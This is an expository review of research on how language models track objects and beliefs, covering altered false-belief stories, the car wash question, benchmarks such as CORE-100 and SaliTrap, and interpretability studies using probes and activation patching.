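The clearest test of newer models on altered stories is in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, R1 and Grok-3-mini. On the altered contents stories, the average of the published scores is 100% for Claude and between 81% and 88% for the other three. Claude's average was 69% with its reasoning turned off. GPT-5's only zero on these stories was for a question about which way a driver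 who can't read will turn at a signpost. The story doesn't give enough information to answer that question.

The models also did well on a transfer story in which someone tells the owner about the move. But they almost completely failed the two changes that GPT-4 had failed in 2023. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. The expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. Every model chose the chest, and Claude's reasoning included the words "This is a classic false belief task".

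De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. But the same models mostly answered correctly when a story stated that the contents of a see-through shoe box were visible. The flower story, by contrast, ends with the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A person could reasonably take this as a hint that he is mistaken, or think that nobody "looks for" a flower that is in plain view. De Haan and colleagues didn't give the story to people, so it isn't clear how many would also choose the chest. Claude's remark suggests that it recognised a familiar type of story, but the story's wording encouraged this.

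A change of one detail can separate recall from tracking, because a model that is repeating a familiar story will give the familiar answer. For a wrong answer to count against the model, though, the changed story has to make sense as it stands. Letting the owner watch the move is a natural change that reverses the answer just as well. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from early 2025 for a set of reworded transfer stories that includes both false and true beliefs. They give o3-mini's accuracy at three settings for how much it reasons:

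| Reasoning setting | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

More reasoning made o3-mini more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, whether or not the character was, and its average score stayed the same. The larger o1 improved on true beliefs as it reasoned more, but only from 37% to 49%, while it scored at least 96% on false beliefs throughout. Both models would have looked close to perfect if they had been tested only on false-belief stories.

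## Everyday questions with an unstated requirement

People who ask a chat assistant for advice rarely say where everything is. In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) names the assistants as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car behind.

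Kévin's question, like the one about Nadia's passport, depends on where an object is. The passport story reports every move, but Kévin's question doesn't say where the car is or that it has to go anywhere, so the reader has to supply both facts. The unstated requirement is a presence constraint, meaning that an object has to be where someone wants to do something to it.

The wrong answers were fluent and often sensible, except that they missed that the car has to be at the car wash. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one that says starting the car and finding a spot would take longer than walking. That answer ends with "Drive only if you're already in the car and it's unsafe to walk."

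### 53 models and 10,000 people

Within days, Wunderlich reported a much larger test in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published by Opper, which sells access to models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 correctly chose "drive". When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times with each model, only five got it right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were wrong every time.

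Some models gave the right answer for reasons unrelated to the need to have the car at the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the first run, arguing that walking 50 metres would pollute more than driving because people replace the calories they burn with food, which takes energy to produce. It made the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded that walking was better. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

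Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback online, put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. In a sample of that size, chance could shift the figure by only about one point, but the poll doesn't show why the others chose "walk". Some may have misread the question or answered without reading it closely. Wunderlich also says that GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-5's answer varied from run to run, while each person in the poll answered once, and most people would presumably give the same answer ten times.

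Critics pointed out that the question is ambiguous, because the car might already be at the car wash. This reading is a little strained, since the person asking would then need a second car to drive there. In Jo's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in none of 20 trials with no further instructions, and in six of 20 when the prompt said that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway. The missing fact may therefore explain some of the wrong answers, but most remained after Jo supplied it.

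### How distance and the car combine

A model that recommends walking may have ignored the car altogether or given it too little weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated these possibilities by varying the distance. They used seven open-weight models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly, and skipped the written answer. After each question they added "Final:" and compared the log-probabilities of the two possible answers:

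s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. The researchers calculated the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop. Distance should affect the choice for the coffee shop but not for the car wash, where a model that treats the car as a firm requirement would score below zero at every distance.

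The table shows the shortest distance at which each model favoured driving:

| Model | To get coffee | To wash the car |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

Every model switched to driving at a shorter distance for the car wash than for coffee, but the change of purpose mostly lowered the whole curve without changing its shape. The average shift was between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model, and the correlation between a model's two curves was at least 0.80. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee, which means odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking, and 4.9 for the car wash, or about 134 to 1. The odds fell by a factor of 33 but still strongly favoured walking. Li and colleagues found the same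 pattern for trips to fill the tank and to replace a flat tyre.

GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues give it little credit because its score still fell as the distance grew and it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away. That seems slightly harsh, since distance is a further reason to drive. A model that always treated the car as necessary could reasonably favour driving more strongly at 10 kilometres than at 10 metres.

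A better reason for doubt is that the model answers differently when it writes. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" in only one run out of ten. A score taken before the model writes any reasoning can evidently be a poor guide to the advice a user would get. By the same measure, GPT-OSS-20B favours walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away. The sweep is good evidence of how these models combine two considerations before they reason, but weaker evidence of the answers they would give after reasoning.

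### Other unstated requirements

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 prompts. The name refers to a rule of thumb, such as "walk if it's near", overriding a requirement that should take priority. The set includes 142 basic questions with a hidden requirement, rewrites without the requirement, versions with stronger or weaker cues or with more or fewer hints, and control questions. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models and had another model grade the answers. Two people who regraded a sample of 300 agreed with its grades about 90% of the time.

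On the basic questions, the models' average accuracy depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

| Requirement | Example of what goes wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car isn't at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A gas station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |

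Presence was the hardest kind of requirement for 12 of the 14 models. Scores on it ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 60%. Presence may have been harder partly because many of its questions mention a short distance, a cue that misled the models more than a low price or a quick method did, whatever the requirement. In 19 scenarios that Li and colleagues wrote in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue ("literally 50 meters from my front door") to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one, which is consistent with the results of the distance sweep.

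The benchmark doesn't establish why presence is harder than capability, but the wording of the questions offers a clue. A question about carrying a sofa home mentions the sofa as the thing to carry, but "Should I walk or drive?" mentions only how a person should travel, so the reader has to notice that the car must make the trip too. Jo found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers when a prompt made it state the task first. In all 17 right answers, the stated task was mainly about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it was about getting the person there.

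### Taking the requirement away

As with tests that use only false-belief stories, a model can score well on these questions by always giving the same kind of answer. A model may answer "drive" either because it takes account of the need to bring the car or because it has learned to default to that answer on walk-or-drive questions. Asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card distinguishes the two cases, because a model that takes account of the car should recommend walking.

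The Heuristic Override Benchmark includes 141 such rewrites, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them than on the basic questions. But the rewrites also changed too many other details. The gift-card version replaces a road trip with a friend's birthday, and the two versions in a typical pair differ in length by about ten words. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a second test, CORE-100, with 100 minimal pairs. In one pair they changed only "couch" to "lamp", which removes the need for a vehicle because a person can carry a lamp.

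Before any model was tested, five people judged each version of every pair. A pair went into the test only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the preferred action for each version, and that action was reversed between the two. Two other people compared the versions side by side to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidate pairs, 100 passed. The car wash question seems to have failed, since its label in the earlier benchmark appears on a list of 15 scenarios that didn't pass validation even after a rewrite. The most famous question of this kind may therefore be a poor test item, as its critics said.

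Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026, choosing between two options. The scoring needs two quantities. Let pA be how often a model chooses the action that the requirement calls for (driving, say) when the requirement applies, and pR how often it chooses the same action after the researchers have removed the requirement. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

A perfect model has pA = 1 and pR = 0, so S = 1. Balanced accuracy, (1 + S)/2, turns selectivity into the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. Three cases show what these numbers add:

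| | pA | pR | S | (1 + S)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.805 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| A model that always says "drive" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

On an ordinary test, which measures only pA, the model that always says "drive" ties with Claude Opus 4.6 for a perfect score. Its selectivity is zero, the same as a coin's. The ordinary score overstates balanced accuracy by

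pA − (1 + S)/2 = (pR − (1 − pA))/2

which is half the amount by which a model's needless precautions exceed its oversights. For GPT-5.4 that is (0.31 − 0.08)/2, or about 0.11. All ten models took needless precautions more often than they overlooked a requirement, so an ordinary test would have flattered every one of them.

The full results, with selectivity calculated before rounding, are below. The last column gives pA for just the 16 presence scenarios.

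| | pA | pR | S | pA, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
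| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |

Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro scores above the human raters' 0.867. Li and colleagues emphasise that the other nine fall short, but the top four models are hard to distinguish from people because their 95% confidence intervals all include the human score. That score also favours people, since the same ratings decided which pairs went into the test. The models in the lower half of the table are clearly less selective than the human raters.

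The requirements that models still overlooked were mostly presence constraints. Pooled over all ten models, pA was 0.73 for presence and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other kinds. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. Needless precautions, by contrast, were about equally common for every kind of requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the presence scenarios, so they no longer showed the old car-wash error, but they still took needless precautions.

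The opposite error usually matters less. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks to a car wash has to go home for the car. Selectivity gives the two errors equal weight. This makes sense for testing whether a model's answer depends on the requirement, but a user choosing a model for advice might reasonably prefer one that tends to make the less serious error.

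Pairs also help show whether a model is repeating a memorized answer to a famous question. By July 2026, the car wash question had circulated widely online for months, so a model could have learned the answer "drive" from its training text. As with the altered false-belief stories, a model that repeated the familiar answer would get the changed version wrong.

Language models can also make mistakes when grading answers to these questions. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of answers whose correctness they already knew. Some of the answers were to modified questions, from which the researchers had removed the original requirement. When GPT-5.4's instructions described that requirement, it rejected 95 of the 96 correct answers to the modified questions. When the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

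### Requests that cannot work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test, SaliTrap, made up of 1,145 longer requests that no plan could satisfy, each with about six distracting numbers. In one, a shopper wants to pay for 280 yuan of groceries with 28 amusement park tokens, mentions a 30 yuan discount, and asks how much change to expect. The right response is that the supermarket won't accept the tokens. In another, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand with an open funnel, and the request gives the distance, the walking pace and the price per trip. The right response is that the sand will run out of the funnel.

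A response passes only if it identifies the problem and doesn't then give the plan or the sum. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, with 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, eight models scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. Models generally did worst when a tool lacked a property the job required, as the funnel does. They also did worse on requests with more numbers, though those requests may have been harder in other ways.

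These figures are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues chose the requests to make models fail. Their program gave each draft to a model, and if the model spotted the problem too easily, another model rewrote the request to hide it better. Requests that made a model fail went into the final set. The program alternated among Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at this stage. All four are among the 12 models with published scores, so those scores are low partly because of how the set was built. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the set as a way to expose weaknesses.

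Models often mentioned the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of all requests. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a problem, but that figure excludes responses in which it recognised the problem and passed. Including them lowers the figure to about 56%.

Wu and colleagues then retested the cases in which four of the models had recognised the problem early but complied, using three new prompts. In the first, they hinted that the task might be impossible. In the second, they stated that the prompt contained an impossible premise. In the third, they left out the shopping or the sand and asked only whether the key fact was possible. The second and third prompts got a correct response in at least 90% of cases from every model. The hint did about as well with three of the models, but worked only 60% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6.

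They conclude that the models have the relevant common sense but fail to apply it. That is probably right for these cases, but the models had already mentioned the problem in all of them, so the knowledge was unlikely to be missing. Missing knowledge is a more serious possibility in the responses that never raised any problem, which the experiment left out. Also, a model could have scored 100% on the bare questions by always saying that the thing is impossible, since that was the correct reply to all of them.

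CORE-100 includes a fairer version of this experiment, because it compares a hint with an equally long clause that doesn't help. Adding that the couch is "far too heavy to carry" improved Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than adding that it has a light grey cover. The gain was 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B, 7 for GPT-5.4, and close to zero for the models that already rarely overlooked a requirement. So the weaker models could often use the requirement once it was stated.

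### Do better prompts help?

If models fail to use what they know, a reminder in the prompt might fix the problem. Published findings on this conflict, in large part because the studies measured different things.

Wu and colleagues tried three general instructions on all of SaliTrap. The most effective told the model to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions could do the job. It raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. The other two instructions added 18 to 21 points, or slightly more. Wu and colleagues describe the failure as largely correctable by prompting.

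Li and colleagues tried similar instructions on four models, but scored the models on both halves of each CORE-100 pair. They told the models to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically significant improvement in selectivity. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Half of the changes in selectivity were decreases. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 take more needless precautions and hardly affected how often it identified a real requirement.

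A fourth instruction asked the model to imagine that the main object or place in the question was unavailable. It is the clearest example of how a prompt can look harmless on one half of the pairs but worsen results on the other. DeepSeek R1's pA stayed the same, but its pR rose by 0.31, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

All of SaliTrap's requests are impossible, so Wu and colleagues' gains have the same problem as gains on a test where "drive" is always the right answer. An instruction that makes a model suspicious of every request would raise its score. The prompted models might also have refused to help with a sensible plan for moving sand in a wheelbarrow, and adding a few hundred requests that can be carried out would have shown whether they did.

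CORE-100 may instead understate how much prompting helps, because it requires the model to give its choice on the first line of its response. A model that reasons in the visible response has to answer before it can follow the instruction to think or list anything, so that reasoning can't improve its answer. DeepSeek R1, the only model that improved, reasons before it starts its response. The answer-first format can't fully explain the results, because GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first and did slightly worse with two of the three instructions. But the format is a reason not to conclude from CORE-100 that prompting never helps.

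Results were more mixed on the Heuristic Override Benchmark, which let models answer freely. The instruction to list conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%, with gains on questions both with and without a requirement. Llama 4 Scout's overall score also rose, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but only because it improved on questions without a requirement. It got worse on those with one, which the instruction was supposed to help with.

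Jo's two small studies also suggest that the order of reasoning and answer matters. The first used the car-wash question at 100 metres and STAR, a job-interview framework that makes the model write down the situation, task, action and result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials with STAR, compared with none without it and six when Jo supplied the facts about the car instead. When Jo followed up on the wrong answers given without STAR by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected nearly all of them, though that question makes the answer almost obvious.

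*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 trials with the same short prompt. Jo then put the STAR instructions inside the prompt of InterviewMate, Jo's product for coaching people through job interviews. That prompt has more than 60 lines and includes advice such as "Lead with specifics". The success rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, in 20 trials each.

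Jo's explanation is that the longer prompt pushes the model to answer before it reasons. In one separate trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. That trial doesn't fit the main results very well. With the profile that scored 0%, none of the 20 responses mentioned at any point that the car had to be there, so the model hadn't simply reasoned correctly too late. The long prompt also included instructions to play a candidate in a job interview and to keep most answers under 60 words, and either instruction could have crowded out the reasoning.

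The studies cover one question and one family of models, and they don't include a version of the question in which walking is the right answer. Jo also didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the STAR prompt, so that model may have answered correctly without it. The studies do show that a prompt that works on its own can fail inside a longer one, which is how most companies would use it.

### SimpleBench and the newest models

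Most of the models above date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. For later ones, the best available results come from SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, which introduces a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations. Some of them depend on noticing that nothing is holding an object up. In one public example, a juggler throws a blue ball one metre into the air and a purple ball two metres, then climbs a tall ladder. The model has to say where the purple ball is now, relative to the blue one. Both are on the ground by the time she reaches the top. As with the car wash question, it is easy to compare the numbers, but the answer depends on a fact the text leaves out.

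SimpleBench has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Scores have risen quickly. An early version of the benchmark's page listed OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7%, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, according to Doroshenko. On the 8 September leaderboard in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra 83.6%, compared with a human average of 83.7%.

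Two models now score above the human average, so the benchmark's title is out of date. Their lead is too small to mean much, because the human average comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, that average could easily be off by five points. It is safer to say that the best models have caught up with people on these questions, after scoring about half as well two years earlier.

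It is harder to say how much of this progress would remain under paired scoring, because CORE-100 and SaliTrap don't include Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. SimpleBench's standard prompt tells models to pick "the most realistic answer", and its questions tend to have a catch, so a model scores higher by expecting one. A minimal pair would help here too. If the juggler caught the purple ball and carried it up the ladder, that ball would end up far above the blue one, and a model that had only learned to expect both balls on the ground would answer incorrectly.

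## Measurements inside the model

Story questions can't easily show whether a model that locates Nadia's passport kept a running record or searched back through the text when asked. Researchers who have a copy of a model can also inspect and change the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

### Probes and patching

For each word of a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises it in a series of steps called layers. A small model may have 8 layers and 512 numbers per word, and large models have many more of both. After the last layer, the model uses the latest word's list to compute the probabilities for the next word.

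A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a fact from one of these lists. To build one for the passport, a researcher would run the model on thousands of similar stories, save the list for the last word at some layer, and label each list with the right location. Training the probe means finding a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is positive when the passport is in the suitcase and negative when it is in the drawer. The researcher then tests the probe on new stories. Suppose that a list had only three numbers, h, and that training produced the weights w:

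h = (3, 2, 1), w = (1, 0, −1)

The score is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = 2. The standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻²) converts this to a probability of 0.88 that the passport is in the suitcase.

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model. If the passport is usually in the suitcase, a probe that always picks the suitcase will usually be right, so its accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. A powerful classifier could also work out the passport's location on its own, since the activations carry traces of every word in the story, though a linear probe is less able to do this.

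Even if a probe does read a fact from the model's activations, the model may not use that fact in its answers. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on an untrained network, with random parameters, that was given moves from the board game Othello. The probes correctly read up to 73% of the squares, compared with 53% for always guessing "empty". Yet the network's top-ranked move was illegal 93% of the time. The activations contained some information about the board simply because the moves were the network's input, and the network had not learned to use it.

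Researchers test whether a model uses a fact by changing the activations and checking how the output changes. In the three-number example, subtracting w once gives (2, 2, 2), which scores zero, so the probe's score no longer indicates where the passport is. Subtracting w twice gives (1, 2, 3), which the probe classifies as "drawer". If the model still answers "suitcase" after either change, its answer did not depend on that part of the activations.

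Activation patching can also locate information inside a model, without a probe. A researcher runs the model on two stories that differ in one detail, such as whether Nadia moves the passport to the suitcase or to a bag. The researcher then copies the activations for one word at one layer from the bag story into the suitcase story and lets the model continue. If it now answers "bag", the copied activations carried the location. Repeating this for other words and layers shows where the information is at each stage.

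### Beakers

Li, Nye and Andreas used both methods in their 2021 study of BART and T5. Each of their texts lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to drain, pour or mix. They trained the models further to predict the next instruction, then trained a linear probe to read each beaker's final contents from the activations for the words that first described it. (In BART and T5, the activations for an early word can reflect later sentences. Most chat models process text from left to right, so theirs can't.)

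The probe was correct for 75% of the beakers in both models, but it was correct for all seven at once in only 14.3% of cases for T5 and 7.6% for BART. Assuming that nothing had changed would be correct for 62.7% of the beakers.

Kim and Schuster went through the probe's successes more closely. Another 24.9% of the beakers had started with liquid in them and ended up empty. These were easy too, because an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" gives the final state regardless of what the beaker held. On the unchanged and emptied beakers together, 87.6% of the total, the probe was right 86.8% of the time. On the other 12.4%, where the answer depended on both the starting contents and the later instructions, it was right 3.1% of the time. Combining the two gives

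0.876 × 86.8% + 0.124 × 3.1% ≈ 76.0% + 0.4%

so nearly all of the reported accuracy came from the easy cases.

The 3.1% figure may understate how well the models track entities. The hard cases often require adding up amounts or knowing what colour red and green make when mixed, and a model could fail at either while still distinguishing the beakers. Kim and Schuster leave open whether the models lacked the ability or the test failed to reveal it.

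Li, Nye and Andreas also used a text adventure game, in which the probe on T5 correctly read 96.9% of the facts about objects. But much of the furniture in this game never moves, and Kim and Schuster found that always giving the most common answer, regardless of the story, would be right 88.5% of the time. The probe made nearly three quarters fewer errors than this method would, so the activations contained some information about the particular story.

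The patching experiment used two texts that described the same seven beakers. One ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. The researchers copied T5's activations for the second beaker's description from the text where that beaker was drained into the text where only the first was. Neither text had both beakers empty, but 75.4% of the instructions T5 then wrote made sense if both were, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts.

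Kim and Schuster object that the copied activations were always for a drained beaker, so they may have carried only a trace of the word "drain". The objection is fair, but the model still used that trace and treated the beaker as empty. The experiment is therefore better evidence that T5 used one fact about a beaker than that it had a full record of the contents.

### Board games and street maps

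Games and maps allow cleaner experiments because researchers know all the rules and control all the training data. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "C4". The training data did not include the rules or describe the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not just memorised games.

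Linear probes got at least a fifth of the squares wrong. A slightly more complex, non-linear probe got as few as 1.7% wrong, though it did no better than a linear one on the untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until this probe's output showed one disc changed, and checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, fell from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked just as well for boards that could never occur in a real game, so the model can't have learned them from examples.

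*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the non-linear probe, rather than the model, might have worked out the board. A follow-up by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), removed most of this worry. They found that a linear probe could read the board if it labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". These labels make sense because the same rules apply to both players. Whether "mine" means black depends on whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't capture that dependence. The researchers could also control the model's moves by adding to and subtracting from its activations.

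Legal moves alone would not have shown any of this. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full, yet it has no information about the board.

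One experiment trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns ("N", "NW" and so on). Separate models were trained on the shortest routes, slightly varied shortest routes, and random walks. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were possible, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But a model with a coherent map should also treat two routes to the same corner alike, since the same turns are possible from there, and the models often failed to do so. A map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

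Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found a good map. They could read the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to put the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination, the model made the right move from there in 93% of 200 trials. Before the edit, it made that move in none of them.

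The model's mistakes came from losing track of the taxi's position on this map. Vafa and colleagues' test rides typically started 32 moves from the goal, compared with about nine for the training rides. Late in a ride, if the goal was still far away, the signal for the taxi's position became so weak that the model sometimes mistook the taxi's intersection for another one. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

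The same kind of reading found much less of a map in the models trained on shortest routes:

| Training routes | Two routes to the same corner treated alike | Trips completed with 10% random detours | Intersections readable with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 8% | 13% |
| Varied shortest | 5% | 3% | 17% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99.6% |

Vafa and another group of colleagues ran a similar study of planets in 2025. As Drożdż and Heilbron summarise it, models trained on planetary trajectories failed to recover the Newtonian mechanics that produced them. An orbit is a smooth, repeating curve, so a model may be able to continue it well without representing any force.

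A model can thus predict well with or without a coherent world model. The shortest-route models gave excellent directions but showed little sign of an internal map, while the random-walk model had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of the current position. Testing only the output would have been misleading in both cases.

The training data probably explains much of the difference. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Othello, the model trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did badly. Random play leads to strange positions that experts mostly avoid, and shortcuts fail in those positions. The random data sets were also much larger, so variety may not be the only reason. Ordinary writing seems closer to expert play, so a model trained on it may not have anything as tidy as Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

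### Finding an object that hasn't moved

In the simplest story questions about location, nothing moves. For example, the apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, and the model has to complete "Box 1 contains the". *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, a 2026 paper by Zilu Tang and colleagues, summarises earlier work on such cases, mainly by Feng and Steinhardt in 2023 and by Prakash and colleagues in 2024 and 2025. According to this work, models mark each object with its place in the order of mention, so that the apple is first and the peach second, and use these markers to find the right object later.

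Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier words to later ones, do this work. At the first mention of Box 1, heads in the early layers attach the peach's marker, "second", to the box. When "Box 1" appears again in the question, heads in the middle layers copy the marker there from the first mention. Other heads copy it to the last word, "the". Finally, heads in later layers find the object with that marker and raise the probability of "peach".

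Tang and colleagues used patching to confirm that the model passes on an object's position in the text, not its name. In one text, the apple was in Box 1 and the jade, mentioned second, was in Box 2. In another text with different objects, the second object was in Box 1. When they copied the last word's middle-layer activations from this text into the first, the model tended to answer "jade". The question was still about Box 1, and the other text never mentioned jade, so the copied information must have been something like "the second one". They also cite newer work that found order is only one of at least three kinds of marker that models combine.

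The model handles instructions to add an object, such as "Put the watch in Box 1", in much the same way. The first step uses mostly different attention heads from those that link the objects in the opening description, but the markers are passed along in almost the same form. Removing an object from a box is harder to explain, because a model that looks back through the text will still find the sentence that put the object there.

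### No running record

Tang and colleagues studied how three open models handle stories in which things change: Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Code Llama (13 billion) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion). They used a slightly reworded version of the boxes test. They first asked whether a model updates the contents of every box as it reads, as in Karttunen's file, or works out the contents of one box only when asked about it.

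Two sets of probes were trained on the activations for the last word before the answer. One set predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each of 100 objects. In Code Llama, their accuracy for objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3. The other set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question was about, and reached about 0.9. Further probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned, so the activations contained the names of objects in other boxes but not their locations. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern.

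The gap looks larger than it is because guessing scores about 0.12 with eight options and 0.5 with two. The 0.9 also overstates how well the probes do, since most of the objects in a text are not in the box in question. The better probes found only 63% of the objects that were in the box, and only 57% of the objects they placed in it were actually there.

Tang and colleagues probed the box numbers within each instruction too, in case the model kept a running record there, but these probes did far worse. They also checked whether the model processes the changes in order from layer to layer after receiving the question. If it did, probes for earlier states of the box should work best in earlier layers, but they worked best in about the same layers as probes for the final state. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts from all over the text at once.

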